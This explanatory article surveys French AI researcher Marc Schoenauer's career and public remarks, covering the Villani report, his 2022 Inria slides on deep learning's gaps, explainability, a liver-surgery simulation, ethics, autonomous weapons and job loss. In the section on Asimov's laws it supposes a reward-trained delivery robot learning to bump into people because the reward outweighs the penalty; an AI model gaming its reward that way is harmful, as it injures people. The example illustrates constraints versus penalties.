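# Marc Schoenauer's public remarks on AI hype, deep learning and trustworthy AI

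## Who is Marc Schoenauer, and where has he spoken about AI?

Marc Schoenauer is a French researcher in machine learning and evolutionary computation, two branches of artificial intelligence in which a computer searches for a good solution instead of following one a programmer has written. He worked at Inria, France's national research institute for digital science and technology, from 2001 until he retired in 2024. In 2017 and 2018 he helped Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, write a report on AI strategy for France and Europe, known as the Villani report. Afterwards he represented Inria on AI in France and Europe. His public remarks on AI touch on the limits of deep learning, trust, people's fears and how a country should support research. Many of them come from documents he co-wrote, so it matters who signed each one.

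### From numerical analysis to learning machines

Schoenauer trained as an applied mathematician. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (Schoenauer, 2023), he entered the École normale supérieure in Paris in 1975, completed a thesis in 1980, and then spent two decades with the CNRS, the national centre for scientific research, at the applied mathematics centre of École Polytechnique. He worked there on numerical analysis and simulation, computing approximate solutions to the equations of physics.

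He gives a livelier account in Inria Alumni's *Marc Schoenauer: "Luck is a state of mind"* (2026). He caught what he calls the personal computing bug when serious research ran on mainframes. He and a colleague from mechanics installed and maintained a computer network shared by the mathematicians and the neighboring solid mechanics laboratory, and his publications suffered. Meanwhile, his partner, Michèle Sebag, had become interested in AI while working in industry and defended a thesis on machine learning in 1990. The two began applying AI to numerical simulation. Also in 1990, at a machine learning conference in Austin, he came across genetic algorithms, an early form of evolutionary computation, and has worked on such methods ever since.

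A small example makes it easier to see what attracted him. Suppose someone loads a shelf with one, two and three kilos of books and measures how far it sags: 2.1, 3.8 and 6.1 millimetres. A very simple model is

sag = *w* × load,

where *w* is a number nobody knows yet. Machine learning means getting *w* from the data instead of writing it in by hand. For any candidate *w* one can compute the three predictions, subtract them from the measurements, square the differences and add them up:

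*E*(*w*) = (2.1 − *w*)² + (3.8 − 2*w*)² + (6.1 − 3*w*)²

The total error is 3.56 with *w* = 1.5 and 0.06, the lowest possible, with *w* = 2. The fitted model predicts a sag of 8 millimetres under four kilos, a load that nobody tried. It also predicts 80 millimetres under forty kilos, when in reality the shelf may have snapped. The three measurements don't show when the shelf will break, so that knowledge has to come from elsewhere, for instance from the mechanics of wood. Combining a fitted model with such knowledge is a hybrid approach.

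Deep learning is the same exercise with a neural network of many layers in place of the single *w*. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers from the layer below and passes them through a simple non-linear function. The weights do the job of *w*, and a large network has billions of them. Training calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats the process many times. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt devised a procedure in the 1950s that learned the weights of an artificial neuron from labelled examples, according to I'MTech's *Why are they called "neural networks"?*, an explainer from a French group of engineering schools, but he and his contemporaries had very little data to train on. Villani told an Assemblée nationale hearing on 7 December 2017 that the best experts had considered neural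 networks a dead end until a team using them won an international competition in 2012.

Evolutionary computation would look for *w* differently. The program draws, say, ten values at random, computes the error of each, discards the worst five, makes slightly altered copies of the others and repeats. This is an inefficient way to find the number 2 for a shelf, but it needs only a score for each candidate, so it helps in problems where there is no useful slope to follow. In designing a mechanical part, for example, a simulation can score each candidate shape, but moving a hole may change everything at once. Schoenauer writes in his CV that this kind of search let him go past the limits of classical methods in design problems, and his project list on the site of LRI, his computer science laboratory, includes several years of "evolutionary chair design".

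Symbolic AI, the older tradition, uses explicit rules, logic and stated knowledge. An engineer might write the rule "if the board is pine and the load exceeds twenty kilos, add a bracket." Anyone can read such a rule and object to it, but someone has to know it before it can be written. Villani listed expert systems of this kind first in his explanation to the Assemblée nationale hearing, alongside learning from examples and learning by exploration. He illustrated how methods combine with AlphaGo, the Go program that studied expert games before it explored moves of its own.

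In 2001 Schoenauer moved to Inria as a director of research, and in 2003 he and Sebag founded a team at its new centre in Saclay, south of Paris. They called it TAO, from the French for "learning and optimisation theme". Schoenauer describes the founding claim in the CV: optimisation and machine learning are "the two faces of the same coin", which he calls obvious now but original then. The shelf shows why it looks obvious, since fitting *w* is already an optimisation problem. (Inria wanted one person in charge, and the couple insisted on two.)

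He counts MoGo and the maturing of CMA-ES among the team's successes. MoGo is a Go program that he regards as a precursor of DeepMind's, and CMA-ES is an evolutionary method for tuning sets of continuous numbers. The team became TAU, for "TAckling the Underspecified", and LRI's short biography *Marc Schoenauer* (2025) dates the change to 2017. Its optimisation side has since almost vanished as people left. He told Inria Alumni that the remaining work includes explainability, bias and frugality, along with a large strand on AI and numerical simulation, which brings him back to where he started, working on the precision, reliability and speed of simulations.

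So he came to machine learning from simulation and evolutionary search, and began working with neural networks later in his career. This background helps in understanding his remarks about them, but it can't substitute for statements he never made.

### The Villani mission

The prime minister, Édouard Philippe, asked Villani for a strategy, and the mission ran from 8 September 2017 to 8 March 2018, according to the title page of Villani (2018), *Donner un sens à l'intelligence artificielle* ("Giving meaning to artificial intelligence"). It was originally planned to last four months, but Villani told parliament in April 2018 that the complexity of the subject had extended it to six.

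Schoenauer is listed first among the members. Four others came from the Conseil national du numérique, which advises the government on digital policy: Yann Bonnet, its secretary general; Charly Berthet, a lawyer; Anne-Charlotte Cornut, a rapporteur; and François Levin, who had studied philosophy and handled economic and social affairs. Bertrand Rondepierre was an engineer at the defence procurement agency. Villani mentions a full-time team of seven in the foreword, but he spoke of six in parliament. The seventh is presumably Stella Biabiany-Rosier, an assistant whose biography comes last.

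Schoenauer was the only one with a research career in AI, going back to the late 1980s. Rondepierre also knew the technology, having earned a master's degree in mathematics, vision and learning and designed AI projects for the armed forces. Villani admits in the foreword that he deeply underestimated AI as a young mathematician. At the December hearing, he recalled that about ten years earlier he had warned a close collaborator that not much was happening in the field.

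There were other links to Schoenauer's laboratory. Yann Ollivier, the first specialist Villani thanks for early guidance, once worked in TAO, and Sebag is on the list of people the mission heard. But that list is very long, and includes Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, along with trade unionists, a chief rabbi and representatives of banks. By early December the team had met about 250 people, mostly at round tables, and had been in contact with some 600. It also collected suggestions from citizens through an online platform and travelled to Palo Alto, Beijing, Tel Aviv and elsewhere.

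The report has six parts, on data and industry, research, work, ecology, ethics, and inclusion, followed by chapters on education, health, agriculture, transport and defence. Villani presented it on 29 March 2018 at the Collège de France in Paris, where President Emmanuel Macron closed the day by presenting the national strategy. In the Inria Alumni interview, Schoenauer mistakenly gives the publication date as March 2019, but the printed report is dated March 2018. He may have been thinking of a report on European media sovereignty that came out in March 2019. According to his CV, he helped Guillaume Klossa, an adviser to a vice-president of the European Commission, write that report.

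It is hard to tell how much of the Villani report is Schoenauer's own work. He writes in his CV that he "seconded" Villani in the writing from October 2017, and the table of contents doesn't assign chapters to anyone. Looking back, he praises Villani's memory and gift for synthesis, and the team's range of viewpoints. He describes the team as undoubtedly left-leaning, although Villani sat in parliament for Macron's party.

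Parliamentary records do not help to separate Schoenauer's views from those of the others, because he is not among the speakers. Villani spoke for the mission at the hearing of December 2017 and again on 5 April 2018, a week after publication. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 14* (2018) covers the April session. Politicians, academics and members of the public asked questions at one or the other.

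### After the report

Schoenauer says the report made him "extremely visible in the field of AI, both in France and in Europe", and invitations followed. He became a deputy scientific director of Inria in 2019. He says the institute created the AI post for him in 2020, and that nobody had defined its scope very well because everyone now works on AI in some way.

He was Inria's lead researcher in two European networks, TAILOR ("Trustworthy AI – Integrating Learning, Optimization and Reasoning") from 2020 and VISION from 2021. At the end of 2021 he agreed to be one of three "sherpas", or preparatory negotiators, for PEPR-IA, the French national research programme on AI. Between 2022 and 2025 he coordinated ADRA-e, a European project supporting the partnership on AI, data and robotics. He became emeritus in May 2024.

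In the Inria Alumni interview, Schoenauer says the worst part of all this was that he no longer had time to read the literature in his own field, while he also had to follow the political news about AI. He kept up through his doctoral students, who he says were very good, but he still found the arrangement unsatisfactory. This matters when reading his remarks, because he followed much of French AI research at second hand during the years when he spoke for it most often.

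### Slides, an interview and a joint report

Schoenauer's most technical public statement on AI is a set of slides in French, *AI@INRIA* (Schoenauer and Lefèvre, 2022), which sets out "issues, challenges and strategy" for the institute. The French culture ministry hosts the file. The title slide lists both names and the date, March 2022, but no event or audience.

A bullet point on such a slide is weak evidence of Schoenauer's own views. It shows that he was willing to present a point as part of Inria's position, but not whether he or Lefèvre wrote it or how firmly he believed it, and any qualification he made aloud is lost. Some of the material is also Inria's own. An early slide reports that 58 of the institute's teams work directly on AI and that 65 researchers contributed to its AI white paper, and it credits the paper's second edition, of 2020, to B. Braunschweig. Inria (2022), the Spanish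 edition, lists both Schoenauer and Sebag as contributors. A phrase on a slide could therefore have come from Schoenauer, Lefèvre or any of several dozen colleagues.

The interview of 11 February 2026 is much better evidence of what he thinks. He gave it to Inria's alumni network, for present and former colleagues, almost two years after his last responsibilities for the institute ended. He answers in the first person, with many jokes and smileys, and openly criticises a ministry. But the interview is a friendly career portrait. The questions cover his path, his memories and his advice to younger people, and none is about what deep learning lacks or whether AI is dangerous, so his views on such things appear only in passing. He is also imprecise about dates. Besides misdating the report, he says in one paragraph that he joined the CNRS in 1980 and in another that he joined in 1981. The English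 reads like a translation from French, so the gist of an answer is more reliable than its exact wording. There is at least one more text of this kind, since the interviewer refers to an earlier piece in which Schoenauer took stock of his field.

The Villani report was written by a team and submitted to the government under Villani's name to advise ministers. Its recommendations are good evidence of what the team agreed to propose, but weak evidence of what any one member would have written alone. Schoenauer has not disowned the report, and he notes in his CV that the government has put several of its recommendations into practice. He does not defend every part of it, though, and in the interview he says the constraints of a measure on researchers working part-time for companies proved untenable.

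Villani came closer than anyone else to attributing a shared conviction to the members. He told the April 2018 hearing at the Assemblée nationale that the danger was not the singularity, the idea that AI might break free of human control, and that the whole team was convinced of this. The words are Villani's, though Schoenauer belonged to that team and there is no sign that he objected.

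## What does he say deep learning lacks, and what would make AI trustworthy?

Schoenauer comes closest to listing deep learning's gaps in his March 2022 slides with Lefèvre, which cover the open problems in each of Inria's fields. Under machine learning, they list learning from unlabelled examples, learning by trial and reward, choosing algorithms automatically, using less data, transferring to new domains, and "all the aspects of trust". Each entry is only a few words long, and they give no arguments for any of them.

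### Little data, new domains

Frugality in data means getting good results from few examples. The shelf model described earlier has one unknown number, so three measurements are enough to determine it. A network with a million weights can match the same three measurements in countless ways, most of which give absurd predictions for a fourth load. Two remedies are to collect more data and to build prior knowledge into the model. The slide on signal processing lists the use of prior knowledge among its challenges.

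Transfer is the problem of moving a model fitted in one setting to another. Suppose the shelf was pine and the next one is oak. The value *w* = 2 is now wrong, but the form "sag = *w* × load" probably still holds, so a single measurement on the oak shelf might be enough to refit *w*. It is much harder to tell which parts of a large network's learning carry over. Moving from simulation to the real world, which the robotics slide covers, is a version of the same problem.

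Schoenauer and Lefèvre return to frugal learning when they discuss language, pointing to "foundation models", large general-purpose models, with 175 billion "nodes". They must mean parameters, since 175 billion is the parameter count of GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020. Nodes are a network's artificial neurons, and parameters are mostly the weights on the connections between them. Two fully connected layers of 1,000 neurons have 2,000 nodes in total and a million weights.

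It's less clear whether they offer these models as an example of the problem or as a way round it. They could be either, because training such a model takes an enormous amount of text, but afterwards it can often pick up a new task from a handful of examples in its instructions. Developers have gone much further in this direction since 2022. The shortage of examples now matters far less to people who use the models on text and images, but training the models is no closer to being frugal.

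Transfer has improved too, though unevenly. *FlowBench* (2026) tests spatial understanding with questions about simulated and real scenes. On the real scenes, GPT-6 Astra scored 89.9% at maximum reasoning effort and people scored 77.2%. Models that the researchers had fine-tuned for the task beat both on the simulated scenes but trailed both on the real ones. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the margins are rough, but the fine-tuned models clearly lost their lead on real scenes. The slides also mention "System I / System II", a psychologists' distinction between quick intuition and slow deliberation. The adjustable reasoning effort of current models is an attempt at slow deliberation, and increasing it raised the scores on real scenes.

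### Symbolic AI, learning and the Chinese room

The first challenge Schoenauer and Lefèvre list under language is to reconcile the symbolic approach with learning. They wrote a question beneath it, "Retour à la Chambre chinoise?" ("Back to the Chinese room?").

The Chinese room is a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the person uses the rulebook to produce answers that would convince a native speaker, without understanding any of them. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough alone for understanding. A well-known objection is that the person is only one part of a system, and that the whole system of person, rulebook and notes does understand. Searle replied that the person could memorise the rulebook and do everything in their head,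 and still wouldn't know what the characters meant.

The question on the slide can be read in at least two ways. The Chinese room runs on explicit rules, so "back to the Chinese room" may be a wry name for bringing symbols back into a field that learning had taken over. Or the authors may have been wondering whether a model that writes fluent text understands what the text is about. The line sits directly under the entry on symbolic AI, which slightly favours the first reading. Neither reading amounts to a claim that language models understand nothing.

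The practical case for joining the two traditions doesn't depend on Searle. A learned model's answers are often right but not guaranteed, while explicit rules are dependable but someone has to write them. The combination has worked best in mathematics. A language model writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small conventional program checks every step against the rules of logic. If a step fails, the model tries again. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used this method in 2024, when the company's systems reached silver-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. By late 2026 AI systems were producing computer-checked proofs of research problems that had been open for decades.

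On this item, the slides still hold up as a research agenda, and the gap they described has narrowed a great deal. But the method needs a formal statement of what would count as success, which mathematicians can write for a theorem but nobody can write for a good diagnosis. Even for a theorem, a person still has to check that the statement matches what they intended.

### The liver simulation

The most detailed technical example in the slides comes from Mimesis, an Inria team in Strasbourg. The task is to simulate in real time how an individual patient's liver deforms during keyhole surgery (laparoscopy). A scan taken before the operation shows where things are, but the liver changes shape when an instrument pushes on it.

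The simulation starts from equations that require the internal stresses at every point in the tissue to balance the forces from outside. Schoenauer and Lefèvre describe the liver as hyper-viscoelastic and anisotropic, which means roughly that its resistance changes as it stretches, depends on time and differs by direction. No formula gives the solution for a body shaped like a liver, so the finite element method divides the organ into small blocks and treats the displacement of each corner as an unknown. Because the equations are non-linear, the solver starts with a guess, replaces the equations with simpler linear ones that hold near that guess, solves those, corrects the guess and repeats. The simulation has to apply a hard push as a series of small ones.

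That takes too long during an operation. The slides cite no paper, but *Simulation of hyperelastic materials in real-time using Deep Learning* (Mendizabal, Márquez-Neila and Cotin, 2019) uses the same approach, and Stéphane Cotin belongs to Mimesis. According to the paper, each step of an interactive simulation has to finish in about 50 milliseconds, but one of the most efficient solvers needed more than 300 milliseconds for a beam cut into 3,267 blocks.

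Their answer is to do the slow work in advance. They apply a random force *f*ₙ to the simulated organ, let the solver compute the displacements *u*ₙ, and repeat this *N* times. Then they choose the weights θ of a neural network *h* to minimise

(1/*N*) Σ ‖*h*_θ(*f*ₙ) − *u*ₙ‖²

This is the squared error from the shelf example again, except that the solver's results take the place of measurements. For a liver 20 centimetres long, the team computed 2,000 simulations in 135 minutes and trained the network on 1,600 of them in another 149. They kept the number low on purpose, because a hospital sometimes has only a few hours between scan and surgery. The finished network predicts a deformation in 3 milliseconds. (The headline speed-ups, 100 times in one comparison and over 200 in another, are for the beam and not for the liver.)

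The average error can mislead, because many points in a liver hardly move when someone presses on one lobe, and they pull the average down. The error was about 0.03 millimetres averaged over the organ and the test cases, and 0.4 millimetres averaged over the organ in the worst case. But at the worst single point the network was 15 millimetres out, which would matter to a surgeon working near a blood vessel. The largest displacements in that test were around 5 centimetres.

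All these errors are also measured against the solver's answer, not a real liver, and a network can at best be as accurate as the simulations it learned from. The solver used a simpler material model than the one on the slide, leaving out time-dependent behaviour and treating the tissue as equally stiff in every direction.

Such a model can more or less guarantee speed, since every prediction takes the same number of operations. It can't guarantee that the forces balance, because the physics enters only through the training examples, so "hybrid" somewhat overstates how closely it combines physics with learning. Tighter combinations exist, such as physics-informed networks, which include the equations in the error that training minimises. One could also put each prediction back into the equations and calculate how far the forces are from balancing, which takes much less computation than solving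 them. That would expose some bad predictions, though it wouldn't reveal that the assumed stiffness was wrong for this patient. Mendizabal and colleagues warn that accuracy suffers for forces outside the range of the training data and that the network works only for the shape it was trained on.

Schoenauer and Lefèvre also write that the model has to change during the operation as new images come in. This is difficult because usually nobody knows how hard the instrument is pushing, and the camera shows only part of the surface. *Real-time elastic partial shape matching using a neural network-based adjoint method* (2023) addresses this with a network trained on 20,000 pairs of forces and displacements. The program searches for the forces whose predicted deformation best fits the visible part of the liver. A network is convenient here because one can calculate how a small change in each force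 would affect the mismatch. The test used synthetic deformations rather than a real patient's tissue.

*HyperShape* (Widmer, Cotin and colleagues, 2026), partly by the same team, tests whether one network could serve many patients. They trained five kinds of network to predict deformations and measured the error relative to the size of the movement. On a single known liver, with 10,000 simulations, the best network had an error of about 4%. When they trained on 92 livers and tested on ones the network had not seen, the lowest error was 17%, so a region that moved 2 centimetres would typically be off by 3 or 4 millimetres. With training only on artificial shapes, or on distorted copies of one real liver, no network got below about 32%. In their two-dimensional tests, errors were still falling beyond 20,000 simulations.

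Two gaps from the 2022 list, frugality and transfer, therefore clearly remain open in the application shown in the slides. Widmer and colleagues conclude that the field needs models that take more account of geometry and physics, which is close to the recommendation in the slides.

The example also helps explain a remark near the end of the slides, that AI is often only a "(small) brick" in a complete system. In the operating room, other components have to turn the scan into a mesh, find the organ's surface in the camera image, estimate where the instruments touch it and display the result. Even if the network were perfect, an error in the mesh could make the overlay wrong. Testing the network alone is therefore not enough, which seems to me a more useful point about trust than most of the longer lists.

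### Robustness, verification and certification

The slide on machine learning lists explainability, transparency and fairness on one line under trust, and robustness, verification and certification on another. Schoenauer and Lefèvre don't define any of these terms.

A model is robust if small or irrelevant changes to its input don't greatly change its output. Verification means proving that a program has a stated property. This is easy for the shelf model, because if the load is between 0 and 5 kilos, the predicted sag of 2 × load is between 0 and 10 millimetres for all of the infinitely many loads in that range. The proof only covers the model, though, and the shelf may still break at 4 kilos. Certification goes further and requires an outside body to accept the evidence that the whole system is fit for its purpose. For a deep network, researchers can calculate similar bounds layer by layer,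 but with many layers the bounds tend to become very loose or take a lot of computation. Often there is no stated property to prove, because nobody can define "contains a pedestrian" in terms of pixels.

Villani's team wrote in 2018 that formal certification of machine learning was still a research topic, and for large networks it remains one. The computer-checked proofs in mathematics don't change this, because the checker verifies individual outputs, not the model that produced them.

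Robustness is better, but failures are hard to predict. *HumanSightBench* (2026) contains 2,876 questions about images that people find easy, from reading text to tracking objects, and current models show consistent weaknesses on them. The failures don't follow a human sense of what is hard, but someone who has watched a model handle a difficult diagram will naturally trust it with a simple one.

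TAILOR, the European network in which Schoenauer led Inria's part, had a longer list. The contents of a draft of its *Strategic Research and Innovation Roadmap* add accountability, privacy and sustainability to explainability, robustness and fairness. According to a project description on APICe, a University of Bologna site, trustworthiness is achievable only by integrating learning, optimisation and reasoning. This is the project's position, not a statement by Schoenauer. "Only" also makes it a strong claim, since the field has yet to demonstrate this outside areas with a reliable checker.

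### Opening the black box

Explainability and transparency are easy to confuse. A company that publishes every weight of its network is transparent, but a rejected loan applicant can't learn from the weights why they were turned down. Fairness is different from both, because a system can treat people unfairly for reasons that are easy to explain.

Schoenauer's slides do not discuss why a network's decisions are hard to explain, but the Villani report, which he helped write, does so at some length. It says that so many pixels and parameters are involved that it is almost impossible to follow a network's path to a decision, and that some other learning methods have the same problem. The team considered it unacceptable to have no explanation at all for decisions about credit, jobs, housing, justice or health.

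Its main proposal was a body of sworn experts who could audit algorithms and databases after the fact and whose findings would stand up in court. Courts, independent authorities and the Défenseur des droits (the French rights ombudsman) could call on it. The auditors would not always need the source code. To test a recruitment site, for example, they could submit large numbers of CVs from women and men with identical careers and compare the invitations to interview. The team expected some companies to cheat by showing auditors a different version of the program, citing the cars that manufacturers had programmed to pass emissions tests.

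It also recommended enabling associations and journalists to run such tests, and cited as a model the American newsroom ProPublica, which had five full-time specialists. It found nothing comparable in France. Developers would have to assess the risk of discrimination beforehand, much as European law already required them to do for privacy risks. It called for research in three areas, taken from a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA: more explainable models, interfaces that are easier to understand, and the psychology of what people accept as an explanation.

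The auditing proposals look better today than the hopes for explanation. Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025) find in *The explainability of AI in the era of deep learning*, part of a series for the French data protection authority, that no method is generally accepted after more than ten years of research. The second part, *Explainable AI techniques* (2025), describes the main ones. LIME makes small changes to an input, records how the output changes and fits a simple linear model to the results. SHAP divides the credit for an output among the features of the input. Suppose a lender's model gives an average applicant a score of 0.50. One applicant's income alone raises it to 0.60, the debts alone lower it to 0.20, and both together give 0.40. Income adds 0.10 if it is counted first and 0.20 if it is counted after the debts, so SHAP credits it with the average, 0.15. The debts get −0.25, and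 the two add up to −0.10, the difference between this applicant's score and the average applicant's.

Berkouk and colleagues report that attackers can manipulate some explanations without changing the prediction. For example, an invisible alteration to an image can make an explanation method highlight the wrong pixels while the network still gives the right answer. More recently, researchers have looked inside networks for patterns that correspond to concepts. Anthropic has done this with one of its Claude models, but outsiders can't reproduce the findings because the model is closed.

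The series also undermines the Villani report's premise that systems made of hand-written rules are explainable by definition. *Explaining AI systems, a problem renewed by the success of deep learning* (2025), by the same three authors, points to French administrations that can't explain the results of their own rule-based software, because the code is decades old and each change in the law has added another layer. Returning to symbolic AI would therefore not be enough to make systems explainable. The EU's AI Act now gives people a right to clear explanations of certain decisions that rest on high-risk systems, but researchers haven't agreed how to provide them.

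### "Good AI"

In the 2026 interview with Inria Alumni, Schoenauer labels his team's work on explainability, frugality and bias "what is known as 'good AI'". The quotation marks suggest that he doesn't take the label too seriously. He pairs explainability with causality, and the detection of bias with its correction. Verification and certification are missing, but that doesn't show he has lost interest in them, because the 2022 slides covered a whole institute and here he is describing one team.

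Pairing explainability with causality makes sense given the lending example. SHAP shows how income affects the model's score, but not whether a higher income would make this person more likely to repay. *How to make AI explainable*, from the research blog of the French telecoms company Orange, describes this as a limitation of most current methods, which capture correlations and not causes. An applicant who wants to know what to change needs the causes. Researchers have begun to build causal versions of LIME and SHAP.

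Detecting bias, for example with the CV test above, is often easier than correcting it, because correction requires someone to decide what fair means. Suppose that 60 of 100 applicants in one group and 40 of 100 in another would repay a loan, and that a lender could identify them perfectly. Approving exactly those people gives the groups different approval rates. Approving 50 in each group makes the rates equal, but it turns away ten people who would have repaid and lends to ten who won't. Better machine learning can't settle which is fair, and Schoenauer does not say in the interview which he would choose.

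## What has he said about fears of AI and the duties that come with it?

A slide in Schoenauer and Lefèvre's 2022 presentation lists privacy, AI with values, ethics (with examples including killer robots and the trolley problem), and weak versus strong AI as societal challenges. It doesn't include Schoenauer's answers to the questions they raise.

### Privacy, values and runaway trams

The privacy entry concerns what someone can learn from a person's private data, which is a wider question than who may see it. Suppose a firm publishes the average monthly salary of a ten-person office as 3,000 euros, then as 2,900 after one person leaves. The ten earned 30,000 euros together and the remaining nine earn 26,100, so the person who left earned 3,900 euros, a figure the firm never published. Machine learning makes less certain inferences of this kind on a far larger scale.

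Villani, Schoenauer and colleagues (2018), in *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence*, the English edition of the Villani report, pointed out that data protection law covers only personal data. A program that decides where to send police patrols can harm the people who live in a neighbourhood even if it uses only neighbourhood totals. The team also wanted victims of breaches of data protection law to be able to get compensation through class actions, which at the time could only stop the offence. France allowed this later in 2018.

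Schoenauer and Lefèvre describe AI with values as "my robot that agrees with me", and a robot could agree with someone in at least two senses. If an elderly man wants to skip his heart pills because they make him dizzy, a robot that does whatever he asks would let him. One that shares his values might remind him that he wants to be at his granddaughter's wedding, and he might find that irritating. His daughter, who paid for the robot, may also have views on what it should do. The phrase works best for a robot with one owner, and it is much less clear whose values a hospital's system should have.

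On the robotics slide, the two authors give Isaac Asimov's laws as an example of "strong constraints". The first of these science-fiction laws forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The others require it to obey people and protect itself, unless this conflicts with an earlier law.

A penalty, unlike a constraint, can be outweighed by a reward. Suppose a robot that learns by trial and reward gets 10 points for a fast delivery and 4 for a slow one, and loses 5 for bumping into somebody. If the fast route always involves a bump, it still nets 5 points, so the robot learns to bump into people. A penalty of 7 would prevent this, but a constraint would rule out the bump however large the reward. A constraint against harm is hard to write, though. An engineer can limit the force of a robot's arm in newtons, but "harm" has no such unit, and Asimov got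 many of his plots from robots that followed the laws and caused trouble anyway.

In the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967, a runaway tram is heading for five people and the driver can steer it onto a track where it will kill one. Most people would steer, but many of them would refuse to push a man off a bridge to stop the tram. Both choices sacrifice one person to save five, so these people can't be judging by the number of deaths alone.

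The puzzle is a somewhat misleading guide to driverless cars, because a car can rarely predict who will die. Its makers mostly decide how to spread small risks, for instance how much room to leave a cyclist when that means driving closer to oncoming traffic. But they make these decisions in advance for every car they sell, which no human driver has ever had to do.

Villani and colleagues thought developers should have public guidance on such questions. They proposed a national ethics committee for digital technology and AI, modelled on the one France has had for medicine since 1983. It would be independent, choose some of its own subjects and involve the public in its debates. They cited as useful a 2017 report on driverless cars, in which a German commission ruled out choosing between victims by age or sex. France started a pilot committee in 2019 and made it permanent in 2024.

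The team also wanted all engineering and computing students to study ethics. They did not mean lessons in good behaviour or obeying the law, because the law often has no answer. One of their examples was whether a program that selects job candidates should look only at their diplomas. They wrote that the developer's moral responsibility increases where no standard exists. They also wrote that the researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs who build AI have a general duty to act responsibly and consider the social and economic effects of their work. These are the team's statements, not Schoenauer's alone.

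The last entry on the slide is "weak and local" AI versus strong AI. Weak AI is built for particular tasks, while strong AI would have general, human-like intelligence. (The philosopher Searle used "strong AI" differently, for the idea that a computer running the right program would have a mind.) The French for "local" is "de proximité", which also describes corner shops. The phrase here may mean AI that stays close to its users' needs, or AI that runs on a nearby device instead of in a data centre. The word "versus" hints at an unstated preference.

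The contrast has become less useful since 2022, because the same general-purpose model can now do tasks as different as writing software, summarising contracts and proving theorems. However, such models still fail on some images that people find easy.

### Killer robots

A killer robot, or lethal autonomous weapon, selects and attacks targets without a human decision. France opened discussion of these weapons at the United Nations in 2013. Villani and colleagues restated the French position that humans are ultimately responsible for the use of lethal force. They wanted France to lead on international rules without giving up advanced weapons beforehand or falling behind other states. These aims conflict when a proposed rule would ban a weapon that a rival state is developing.

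The team suggested a scale of autonomy for weapons, like the 0-to-5 scale for cars, rather than a line between autonomous weapons and all others. Remote-controlled systems, missile defences, torpedoes and guidance systems would not count as lethal autonomous weapons. The team noted that many experts thought a weapon able to adapt to any situation as a human does was a long way off.

The scale makes sense, but some of the hardest cases fall among the exemptions. In the war in Ukraine, some drones lock on to a target the operator has picked and steer themselves over the final stretch if jamming cuts the radio link. That is guidance, but if the software then lost the target and went for a similar vehicle nearby, a machine would have chosen whom to kill, using the same camera and explosive.

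The report also proposed an observatory for the non-proliferation of autonomous weapons, similar to those for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The team argued that civilian companies now develop the components, so anyone with a grounding in AI could turn them into a weapon. This also limits what an observatory could do, because inspectors who can look for centrifuges can't count the copies of an image-recognition program.

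### The ministries and the lorry drivers

Schoenauer's own strongest remarks on the duties of government come from his 2026 conversation with Inria Alumni, where he recalled how differently official institutions had reacted to AI in 2017 and 2018. He said the ecology ministry's team was almost militant and determined to make the most of AI for its cause. The gendarmerie, a military force that polices mainly rural areas and small towns, came perfectly prepared and had already considered how people might misuse AI and how to prevent it. He accused the economy and finance ministry of "shameless cynicism", saying it didn't care if the job of lorry driver disappeared, as long as this happened gradually enough to avoid large-scale unrest. He said the trade unions' reactions varied just as much, but didn't name any unions.

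This is one participant's memory of meetings some eight years earlier. He says the team met only one member of the economy minister's staff, and the line about lorry drivers is his paraphrase, given without the adviser's account. The French text of the report partly supports him, since Villani called the ministries' maturity on AI "très inégale" (very uneven), but that remark describes their progress and doesn't explain anyone's motives.

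His praise for the gendarmerie also needs a qualification, because a force can prepare well for other people's misuse of AI and still need someone to check its own use. In the report Schoenauer helped write, Villani and colleagues listed gendarmeries among the forces looking into software that predicts crime, and warned that a police officer would find it easier to follow an algorithm's patrol route than to object to it.

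Gradual change can protect drivers, so wanting it isn't necessarily cynical. If 3% of drivers retire each year and the number of jobs falls by 3% a year, nobody has to be dismissed. If the number falls by 15% a year, four out of five of the lost jobs belong to people who weren't about to retire. Schoenauer objects to caring about the pace only for the sake of public order. A driver who loses his job is no better off when too few others have lost theirs to block a motorway.

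The team wanted the state to do more for such people. They proposed a permanent public "lab", involving the state, unions and local authorities, to forecast which jobs were at risk and test remedies. Career advisers would seek out people in those jobs instead of waiting for them to ask for help.

They also saw a flaw in how France funds retraining, because companies contribute according to their payroll. Suppose the rate is 1%. A haulier with 1,000 drivers on 30,000 euros a year pays 300,000 euros, while a software company with 50 engineers on 80,000 euros pays 40,000. If the software company's program replaces all those drivers, it still pays 40,000, and the haulier's contribution largely disappears. The team proposed negotiations on sharing the gains between such companies, but no formula.

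Lorry drivers are a vivid example but were never the largest group at risk. Villani and colleagues cited figures from the Employment Advisory Council, a body attached to the prime minister, in which drivers held about 49,000 of the most exposed jobs and cleaners held 320,000. The council considered a task easy to automate if a machine set the pace, the worker never had to switch to an unscheduled task, other people solved any problems, and there was little contact with the public. Much office work doesn't meet these criteria, but language models can now do a good deal of it. The team did warn that white-collar workers were also affected and that no occupation could be considered safe.

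Driverless lorries have progressed more slowly than language models. The American company Aurora began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in 2025, but soon put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the lorry's manufacturer. The International Road Transport Union estimated in 2024 that European hauliers had more than 400,000 vacancies for drivers.

In France, jobs remain a prominent fear. Senator Stéphane Piednoir mentioned them when he opened *Où va l'IA ?*, a hearing held by parliament's science and technology office (Opecst) in the 2025–26 session. In the same session, a committee held the round table recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Effets structurels prévisibles de l'intelligence artificielle sur le marché de l'emploi*. Its full title includes the question of whether anyone can anticipate these effects. Villani's team had proposed a lab to do so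 some eight years earlier.

### When advice goes wrong

Schoenauer told Inria Alumni that he also learned from the mission how hard it is to predict the side effects or misuse of the measures one recommends, even if this seems obvious in hindsight. He gave the measure on researchers working part-time for companies as an example, but didn't elaborate.

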